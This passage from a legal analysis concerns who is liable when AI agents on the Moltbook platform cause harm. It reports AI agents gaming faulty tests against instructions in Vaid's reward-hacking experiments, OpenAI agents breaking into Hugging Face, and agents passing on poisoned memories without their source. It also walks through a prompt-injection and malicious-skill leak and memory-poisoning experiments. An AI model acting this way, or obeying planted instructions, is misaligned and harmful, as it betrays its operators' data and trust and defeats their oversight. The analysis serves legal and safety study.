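A company that outgrows the exemption keeps it for another 12 months, but only if it loses its small status under the rule on exceeding the size limits for two years in a row. The Commission's guide to that rule treats takeovers differently, so a small firm bought by a large one can lose its status immediately. On that reading, the additional duties have applied since Meta took over. A more generous reading would delay them until about spring 2027. If Meta itself is now the provider, there is no grace period, because Meta was not a small company.

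### What the designation of ChatGPT means

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

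The decision shows that the Act can apply to a service that writes its own answers. The definition of a search engine covers results "in any format", which can include a summary as well as a list of links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) bases the case for designation partly on ChatGPT's storage of prompts and of customized chatbots made by users, which resembles hosting.

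Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its European audience. Many conversations involve no search, and it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right. They suggest that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

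The designation also does not determine who is liable for a false answer. It imposes duties to assess and reduce risks, but the hosting exemption still depends on who provided the information. The designation does not cover every product built on an OpenAI model. An OpenClaw agent that sends text to a GPT model is not using ChatGPT's search service, and Moltbook does not become a search engine by displaying what that agent writes. The designation of Reddit is the closer precedent for Moltbook, since the two sites work in much the same way and differ mainly in size and in who posts.

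### The UK's answer: a bot can be a user

The UK kept the hosting exemption it had adopted from an earlier EU law, so a British host that doesn't know about unlawful content still has a defense against claims for damages. The *Online Safety Act 2023* adds safety duties, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Most of these duties concern "user-generated content", meaning content from one user that another user may encounter.

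Under section 55(4), content counts as a user's if the user produced or shared it with software or an automated tool. A bot also "is to be regarded as a user" if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider".

EU law recognizes only people and organizations as recipients of a service, and Section 230 in US law refers to a "person or entity", so a court applying either has to find a person or organization behind the agent. Under British law, an agent can count as a user without a court deciding whether it is a person. An ordinary Moltbook agent reads and answers posts, so it qualifies as a user even if nobody can find its operator.

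| Who runs the agent | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| An outside operator | The agent is a user | The post is probably the operator's information |
| A user, with an AI tool supplied by the platform | The output is user-generated content, in Ofcom's view | Disputed, because the platform's AI helps write the post |
| The platform, or a contractor on its behalf | The agent is not a user, and the post is the provider's own content | The hosting exemption does not apply |

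The entry on supplied tools comes from Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Users of one service had created chatbots that imitated real people, including two girls who had died. Ofcom stated that anything these chatbots produce counts as user-generated content, and that AI-generated material shared by users is regulated in the same way as material made by people.

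If Moltbook's own assistant published a daily summary, the rule for platform-run agents would place the summary outside the duties on user-generated content. Every reply to it might also fall outside those duties, because the Act exempts comments on a provider's content and further comments on those comments. That exemption makes sense for readers' comments under a newspaper article, but on Moltbook it could remove a long discussion among outside agents from the main safety duties because the platform's assistant had started it.

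The word "controlled" raises the same question about Moltbook's instruction file as the EU rule does. The answer matters less in Britain, because an agent's posts can still count as content its operator produced with an automated tool.

Section 55(4) is also limited to the Act's definition of user-generated content. The provisions that follow section 226, “Provider” of internet service, define a "United Kingdom user" as an individual in the UK or an organization formed there. An agent is neither, so agents do not count when assessing whether a site has enough British users to be regulated. Human readers in the UK count even if they never register.

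The same provisions define harm as physical or psychological. They mention harm that occurs when "individuals act" because of what they read, but not harm that occurs when software does the same. A planted instruction that makes an agent delete its owner's files therefore fits the Act poorly. Fraud fits better, because the Act requires platforms to deal with content that amounts to certain crimes, including fraud.

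### Where Ofcom's powers end

Reed and colleagues argue that agents are hard to fit into the Act's definition of a regulated service, which assumes that a user generates or shares the content. They imagine a company that tells an agent to promote its business and lets the agent decide what to post. They ask whether a user has generated the content if the agent then prompts the platform's own AI to write it.

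Section 55(4) resolves most of this. The agent is either a user or a tool that the company has applied, and Ofcom does not think it matters where the content was created. It is less clear whether a service that only bots can use is regulated, because section 55(4) does not expressly extend to the definition of a regulated service. That doubt does not apply to Moltbook, because people can read it.

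The Act has a clearer gap for AI that does not post to other users. Ofcom was investigating X over illegal images made with Grok, a chatbot from the same company. It said on 3 February 2026 that it could examine whether X had dealt properly with the risk of users encountering such images on X, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Ofcom as saying that chatbots are not regulated if people can interact only with the chatbot and "no other users". Services that search the internet or generate pornography are exceptions.

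Ofcom's powers therefore depend on where an agent acts. If an agent posts a scam on Moltbook, Ofcom can ask what Moltbook did about the risk, but the Act does not cover the same scam sent by email, because it excludes emails.

The Act would do little for the builder even on Moltbook. Defamation is not a crime in Britain, so a false accusation is generally not "illegal content" under the Act, and Ofcom does not award compensation to victims. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 is more useful to the builder. It gives a website operator a defense if it did not post the statement itself, but the defense fails if the builder cannot identify who posted the statement, sends the website a proper notice, and gets no adequate response. Moltbook's position is therefore weaker in England when the agent's operator is anonymous, whereas anonymity makes no difference under Section 230.

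### Data protection as a way around the exemption

The Digital Services Act leaves EU data protection law unaffected. The Court of Justice showed how much this can matter in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

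Under the hosting rules, such a quick response would normally have been enough. But the Court held that the site was also a controller of the woman's personal data, meaning that it helped decide why and how the data were used. Its terms allowed it to copy, distribute and alter advertisements for its own commercial purposes. As a controller, it could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its data protection duties.

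The Court required the site to identify, before publication, advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, sex life, religion or political views. The site then had to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse to publish the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take measures against copying. The Court did not consider these requirements a general duty to monitor.

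These duties would be very hard to meet on a platform populated by agents. Suppose the shop's agent writes on Moltbook that a named customer has ordered medicine for a particular illness. Moltbook would have to recognize the health information before the post appeared and establish whether the customer had consented. Neither the agent nor the shop owner can consent for the customer. If the post were about the operator's own health, Moltbook would still have to confirm who the operator is.

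The ruling might not extend that far. It concerned a marketplace for advertisements under the older hosting rules, and a court might distinguish a discussion forum with different terms. But the Digital Services Act contains a similar exception for data protection, so the reasoning probably still applies under that Act. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

The builder could also use this route if they are a named individual and Moltbook is a controller. Moltbook would not have to check an accusation of cheating in advance, because such an accusation is not normally sensitive data. But it would have the ordinary duty to keep personal data accurate, and the hosting exemption does not remove that duty. A building company could not make this claim, because EU data protection law protects only human beings.

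### AI output as the company's own words

A company can also lose the exemption because the disputed words are its own. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) held that Google could not use the Digital Services Act's exemption to avoid liability for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that Google's AI summaries had confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams and subscription traps. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the first source listed did not mention the publishers. The court found that the AI had rewritten material in its own words and added claims that appeared in none of the sources. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves.

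The ruling is a temporary injunction from a lower court, and Google has said it will appeal. Google had also failed to respond appropriately to a warning letter from the publishers, so it might have lost even if the court had treated it as a host. The exemption also does not prevent injunctions, as the court itself noted, according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The finding that the words were Google's own would matter more in a claim for damages over a summary nobody had complained about.

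Another German court, in Berlin, reached a different result four days later in a trademark case. Google's AI had mentioned branded perfumes while pointing users to cheaper imitations. The law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the court did not regard this as Google's own use of the trademarks, and that the AI's text had largely stayed within the content of the ordinary search results. The two cases involved different legal tests, so they do not conflict directly, but they suggest that a company is in a weaker position when its AI invents something than when it repeats what others have published.

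If Moltbook's own assistant invented an accusation while summarizing the day's posts, the Munich reasoning would apply almost exactly. It is much less useful against Moltbook when an outside agent makes the accusation, since Moltbook did not generate the words. The claim would then have to be against whoever generated them, which could be the agent's operator or the model developer.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as acting for the operator who deploys them, just as a company is responsible for summaries by writers it hires. The Munich court, as PPC Land quotes it, based responsibility on Google's role as the "provider" of the AI, a term it also connected to the EU's AI Act. Google had both developed and deployed the AI, so the court did not have to choose between the two roles. An OpenClaw agent is usually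 developed by one party and deployed by another.

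## The manipulated agent: attackers, software makers and model developers

The stranger who planted an instruction for the shop's agent is the person most to blame for the leak, and probably the hardest to find. The customer whose data leaked will therefore try to hold the shop owner, the makers of the software and the model, and perhaps Moltbook responsible for the decisions that let the trick work, and each of them will blame the stranger.

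### Following the leak step by step

Suppose the leak takes a week. On Monday, while the owner is asleep, the shop's agent makes a routine visit to Moltbook and reads a post praising a skill for sorting order records. It notes in its memory file that the skill is reliable. On Friday the owner asks it to tidy up the orders. The agent finds the note, installs the skill and runs it, and the skill copies the customer file to the stranger's server.

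The table lists who could have stopped the leak at each step. The costs are rough judgments.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger publishes the post and the skill | Moltbook, or the directory that carries the skill | Screen posts, or scan skills for code that sends data out | High for posts, because a planted recommendation looks like a sincere one; lower for skills, which are fewer and easier to test |
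| The agent reads the post | Shop owner | Use a separate agent, without customer data, for Moltbook | An hour or two of work, and perhaps a second subscription |
| The agent saves the recommendation | Maker of the agent software | Keep background reading apart from the owner's conversations, and record where each memory came from | Some engineering work, done once for all users |
| The agent installs the skill and the file leaves | Software maker and shop owner | Require approval for new skills and for sending data to new addresses | Frequent small interruptions |
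| The same step | Model developer | Train the model to be suspicious of such requests | High, and the protection is only partial |

The customer could not have prevented the harm. Legal scholars often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For this one shop, that is the owner. But the owner would have had to know about the danger, and thousands of other owners would each have had to take the same precaution. The software maker could protect all of them by changing a default setting. Both arguments seem sound, and together they favor sharing the loss rather than placing it on one party.

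### An experiment on memory

There is experimental evidence about the least familiar step, in which the agent saves the recommendation. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when OpenClaw wakes an agent on schedule to check outside sources. By default, this background run shares a session with the owner's conversations, so anything the agent reads on Moltbook can enter the same working memory it uses to answer the owner. The chat window normally hides the run, and the owner sees no message if the agent decides that nothing needs attention.

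The researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook, because an experiment on the real site would have exposed other people's agents to false content. They let OpenClaw agents browse the copy in the background, then gave them tasks involving software security, financial decisions and academic references. The planted posts contained false information but no hidden commands. There were three tests:

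- In the same session, the false posts misled agents at rates of up to 61 percent. The appearance that many others agreed with a claim had the most influence.
- When agents saved notes as part of their normal routine, false content entered long-term memory at rates of up to 91 percent. It affected behavior in a later session at rates of up to 76 percent.
- When the researchers mixed the false posts with ordinary ones and let OpenClaw trim older material as usual, some of the false content still carried over into later sessions.

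These are the highest rates the researchers found, so they do not describe a typical agent and cannot be multiplied to get the overall chance of harm. The tests used a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. In February someone proposed a change that would remove uneventful background runs from the session record, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this would not fix the basic problem, because the agent would still do its background reading in the same session as the owner's requests.

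A filter that looks for hidden commands would not have stopped the posts in this experiment, so an owner or software maker who relied on one would have guarded against only part of the danger. The agent may also retain information without its source and later present it as its own knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues call "source laundering". An owner who asks on Friday why the agent chose a skill may get an answer that doesn't mention Monday's post. This makes it harder to blame the owner for trusting the answer, and harder for the customer to trace the stranger.

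### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

A careless person is not liable for a harm if a court finds that a later event was so independent that it should count as the real cause. Lawyers say such an event "breaks the chain of causation". The classic example is a deliberate crime by someone else.

Courts once applied this idea strictly. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railroad spilled gasoline and a man ignited it with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had lit the match to cause a fire. The state's courts abandoned the strict rule in 1991.

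Under an exception to the modern test, a crime does not break the chain if the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers civil wrongs, states this rule in section 449. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house left the door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewelry. The decorator was liable because theft is the main reason for locking a door.

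The shop owner is in much the same position as the decorator. Giving customer records to an agent that reads strangers' posts is careless because a stranger may use the agent to take them. The result would be different if the owner's only mistake had been failing to cap what the agent spent on model fees, because the risk that makes that failure careless is a large bill, not data theft.

English courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, and it mattered in *Stansbie* that the decorator had a contract with the householder. The shop's customer similarly had dealings with the shop. If the hijacked agent defrauded someone with no connection to the shop, that person would find it harder to show that the owner owed them a duty.

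EU data protection law leads to a similar result. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), the Court of Justice held that an organization does not escape liability merely because a criminal took the data. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The shop owner would therefore have to show that the file was appropriately protected even though the agent had access to it while visiting Moltbook.

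### Is prompt injection too well known to be a defense?

A planted instruction might never break the chain of causation if everyone knows that strangers plant instructions for agents. There is a good case for this view. Security specialists have warned about prompt injection since 2022, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points to published lists of the main attacks on agents. Even in Moltbook's first weeks, about 1.5 percent of posts were malicious. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) includes manipulation by prompt injection among the situations likely to raise liability questions under Senator Mark Warner's bill on consumer agents.

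Repeated incidents also make claims of ignorance less believable. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents broke into another organization's systems could say it did not know this might happen. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who connects an agent to private data after years of warnings.

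But an owner cannot always foresee the harm an attack will cause. Someone who installed OpenClaw over a weekend may not know about a danger that security researchers know well, although courts ask what a reasonable person would have known, not just what this person knew. The kind of harm may also be unexpected. An owner who gives an agent access only to a public calendar can foresee false appointments, but perhaps not that an attacker will exploit an undiscovered software flaw to reach a neighbor's computer. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that later barred the autonomy defense, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts may struggle with foreseeability when autonomous systems cause harm.

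A defendant may also have taken every reasonable precaution. If the shop owner had kept the customer file on another machine and required approval for every new skill, and the attacker still got through, the owner would not have been negligent, even though the attack was foreseeable. If courts treated every foreseeable injection as the operator's fault without asking whether the operator was careless, they would be imposing strict liability while calling it negligence.

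It seems that prompt injection should rarely break the chain of causation when someone has given an agent access to private data, strangers' text and a way to send information out. The question then is which precautions were reasonable. This is difficult because nobody has a complete technical solution, but courts are used to answering such questions.

### Skill authors

Someone who writes a skill to steal data is an attacker, and the only real difficulty is finding them. Responsibility is harder to settle when the author is careless. Someone might publish a legitimate skill for sorting a shop's orders that sends the records to an unprotected server for processing, where a thief could find them. A negligence claim is possible, but the author would argue that they gave the skill away and never dealt with the shop's customers.

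Strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, is also a poor fit because many skills consist mostly of written instructions, and US courts generally do not treat the ideas in a text as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might count as a product. A skill seems more like a chart than a book because the agent carries out its instructions without anyone reading them first.

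### Makers of free agent software

OpenClaw's maker chose the settings that mattered most in the leak, including whether the agent's background reading shares a session with its owner's requests and whether a new skill needs approval. The usual argument for holding the maker liable is that it could have made the product safer for everyone at once.

In the United States, however, strict product liability generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. The customer would probably have to sue the OpenClaw Foundation for negligence and persuade a court that people who give software away owe a duty to the customers of whoever installs it. Free software normally comes with a license stating that users take it "as is". Like Moltbook's terms, that license should not bind the customer, but a court may still find it unfair to hold volunteers liable for losses from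 uses they did not know about and earned nothing from.

Another objection to holding contributors liable is practical. Anyone can copy and change open-source software, so a defect may come from someone else's version. If contributors feared lawsuits, they might stop publishing fixes or discussing flaws in public, which would leave operators with less information about the risks they are taking.

The argument is much weaker for a company that sells a ready-made OpenClaw service. The company earns money from the product, chooses the settings its customers receive and can issue fixes, so a court has far better reasons to hold it to a professional standard.

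### Model developers

The shop's agent would not have leaked anything if its model had refused to install the skill. Unlike any individual operator, model developers see attacks on many customers and can use one case to train their next model to resist similar attempts.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, stresses that only developers control a model's design, training and testing. In its summary of a model product liability bill, the group argues that developers nevertheless use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. It also notes that US courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. A second proposal from the group (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, because victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds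 the evidence. That proposal covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help the shop's customer.

Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or see how people use it, and users may remove its safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, suggests that Congress consider strict liability for developers when criminals misuse models with openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that release is irreversible, so the decision to release is the developer's last chance to prevent harm. The proposal is aimed mainly at disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Applying it to ordinary leaks would expose developers to large damages for models they gave away for free.

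### Defective software under the EU's new directive

The EU has settled several of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

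Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the effect of its ability to keep learning after release
- the effect of other products that people are likely to use with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

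These factors apply well to agent software. An agent that learns from strangers' posts and installs strangers' skills may be defective because of how it interacts with other products, even if its own code has no errors.

The directive also covers cases where the attacker is absent. Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage, and a recital gives the example of a person who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. These powers partly answer the objection that victims cannot find out what happens inside laboratories.

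A manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A known defect that nobody can fix does not qualify, so the defense should be of little use when the harm results from a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

The directive is much less useful on Moltbook because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and its recitals generally treat supply by nonprofits as non-commercial. The OpenClaw Foundation is therefore probably exempt. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product is liable for defects in both the free component and its own work.

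The other limit is that the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover the copying of data, and a recital states that violations of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. The shop's customer would therefore have no claim under the directive for the leak, however defective the software was, and data protection law is the more useful route. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs after reading a planted post might have a claim under the directive.

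### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to different parties but gives victims no right to compensation. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the AI system separately. The model's developer and the system's provider have different duties, and a deployer, who uses the system, may have others. The Act does not define "agent", and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

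In the shop's case, the company that trained the model is the model provider, the OpenClaw Foundation is probably the system provider, and the owner is the deployer. But a private person who runs an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. The Act also exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. When a hobbyist runs an OpenClaw agent, the model provider may therefore be the only party with significant duties under the Act.

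The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", generally including those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against attacks. The rules for high-risk systems require much more, including resistance to manipulation by outsiders, but they cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They would not normally cover an agent that answers a shop's emails, so the EU's plans to postpone them would make little difference to such an agent.

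The Act can still help a victim indirectly. A breach of its safety requirements may help show that a product was defective, and national courts may treat the breach as evidence of negligence. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have eased the victim's burden of proof in negligence cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The American proposals of autumn 2026

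After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress began to consider who should be liable for such attacks.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. Johnson explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that accounts of the incident would read something like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not use the current law for these cases.

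Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only a plan to introduce it.

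According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

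The bill is about hacking, so it would not clearly cover the shop's leak. The agent had permission to read the customer file, and the problem was where the file went. The bill would apply much more clearly if a planted post had led the agent to enter another company's server with a stolen password. Even then, the shop owner could argue that they did not know the agent would do this. The developer would find that defense harder to make, because the "should have known" standard does not require actual knowledge.

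Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This could be far more useful to the shop's customer, who is a third party. But the title of Trahan's release, also carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harm that developers' own agents cause. A model developer would surely reply that an agent a shopkeeper assembled from free software is the shopkeeper's agent.

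The AI LEAD Act, an earlier and more conventional bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Attorneys general and private individuals could sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

The White House prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not make them liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ohm is more optimistic about civil claims. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he describes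 the common law as flexible enough for new technology, though he also asked Congress for strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm would limit strict liability to serious physical injury or death, which would again leave out the customer.

### The case against developer liability

The shop owner knows that they have connected a general-purpose model to a customer file and a forum full of strangers, but the developer that sells access to the model does not. Making the developer pay would weaken the owner's reason to keep the file and the forum apart, and would spread the cost of the owner's decision to every other user through higher prices.

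Competition is another concern. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* summarizes the objections that heavy regulation may hold back innovation and that unclear liability may deter startups. A large company can insure itself or absorb a judgment that would ruin a small one, so strict rules might strengthen the companies they were meant to restrain. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's 2025 bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, several Republican senators were more worried about falling behind China.

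Supporters reply that liability encourages companies to think about safety while designing a product. This argument is persuasive when a developer did not use a known safeguard. It is less persuasive for attacks that no current model can reliably resist, because the developer can then avoid liability only by limiting what its model can do or who may use it. Some people would welcome those limits, but a lawsuit over one leaked file is a poor way to decide which products should exist.

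Unlike those who would concentrate on operators, Pearson (2026) proposes protecting the end users of AI from negligence claims because the technology is complex and unpredictable. That would be reasonable for a user who could not have known about a hidden flaw, but as a general rule it would go too far on Moltbook, where separating an agent from private data takes little effort and requires no understanding of how the model works. A negligence standard that judges developers by the safeguards available at the time seems easier to defend than either strict liability for everything their models do or immunity for the people who deploy them.

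### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the stranger uses the leaked file to impersonate the shop and defrauds a customer of $100,000. A court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the stranger, 20 percent to the shop owner, 15 percent to the software maker and 5 percent to Moltbook. Nobody ever finds the stranger. The percentages are illustrative and assume the court found a valid claim against each party.

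Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The shop owner pays $20,000, the software maker $15,000 and Moltbook $5,000. The customer recovers this $40,000 but not the attacker's $60,000 share.

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from any of the defendants, who then divide the loss among themselves. If they spread the attacker's share in proportion to their own, the owner pays $50,000, the software maker $37,500 and Moltbook $12,500.

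The difference grows as defendants drop out. The table keeps the original percentages throughout, although some courts would recalculate them.

| Who can be made to pay | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, software maker and Moltbook | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Owner and software maker, because Section 230 protects Moltbook | $35,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the owner, because the software maker is not liable either | $20,000 | $100,000 |
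| Only the owner, who has $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

How much a victim can recover from each liable party depends on the place and the type of claim. US states differ widely. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses, but several liability for harm such as emotional distress. In England, each party liable for the same damage normally owes the whole amount and can seek contributions from the others. The EU's product liability and data protection rules also allow a victim to recover everything from one liable party.

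A later *Restatement*, on dividing responsibility, supports joint and several liability when a defendant's fault was failing to protect someone from a particular kind of deliberate wrong. This can seem harsh on an owner who was 20 percent responsible and has to pay for everything. But the decorator who left the door unlocked would have a weak case for paying less because the thief was more to blame. The same reasoning applies to the shop owner, provided the owner was careless about this danger. It applies less well to a defendant whose mistake had little to do with theft.

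A hobbyist with no insurance and few savings may be unable to pay even their own share, and then neither rule helps the customer much. Victims therefore have a strong reason to look for a company to sue, even one with a small share of the fault.

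## Harm that no single party caused

Dividing a loss among several defendants assumes that each of them did something a court can fault. But on a platform with thousands of agents, each agent may do something minor and lawful that causes damage only in combination with what the others do.

Suppose an agent on Moltbook posts, truthfully, that a family-run seed shop offers an excellent free planting calendar. Within a few minutes, 10,000 agents belonging to 10,000 different operators fetch it, a rush that programmers call a thundering herd. The shop's website crashes and stays down for two days in the busiest week of spring, which costs the shop $20,000 in sales. Any 3,000 of the agents would have been enough to crash the site.

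Other harms can build up in the same way. One agent writes that a builder may have overcharged a customer, a thousand others repeat the remark in their own words, and some leave out the "may". No single post is worth suing over, but together they ruin the builder's reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes household agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next supplier, which does the same.

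A coordinated campaign can produce the same pattern, but whoever runs it means the accounts to act together. Someone can also start a herd on purpose. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies attacks in which many similar trading agents read one planted post and their orders reach the market together. If someone had praised the planting calendar in order to crash the shop's site, that person would be responsible, and the operators much less so.

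### Agents that copy one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six commercial models and registered each design in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

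Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

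This is good evidence that one agent's conduct can change another's, mainly because Vaid controlled what agents saw in most of the experiments. The 44 percent figure is weaker evidence by itself, since Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network. The effect also depended on the task and the model. None of the network agents cheated on a second problem. They all ran on one OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

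Conditions on Moltbook are very different. Vaid's agents shared a task, faced a rule that kept them from succeeding, and could see a cheat that worked. Moltbook's agents have different operators, models and purposes, and may have no use for what they read. Li and colleagues found that no agent or post had a lasting influence there. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more signs of influence. Agents posted more after getting many upvotes, and early hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, though agents usually withdrew from quarrels rather than escalating them.

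Something closer to Vaid's result may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that seems to have spread through a real group of agents, but it is unclear how strong the effect was, and the group had a single operator. The experiments show that copying is foreseeable on an open platform, but not how often it happens. The agents in those experiments also broke an explicit rule, while the agents that crashed the seed shop's site broke none.

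### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents can also act alike without influencing one another, because many of them run on the same few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

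Operators who each sensibly choose the best model may end up with agents that fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off when they all use it than if they had made less precise but independent judgments.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. This matters for blame, since people might have made the same mistake on those questions. But the builder suffers just as much whether a thousand agents repeat a falsehood because it is convincing or because they share a flaw.

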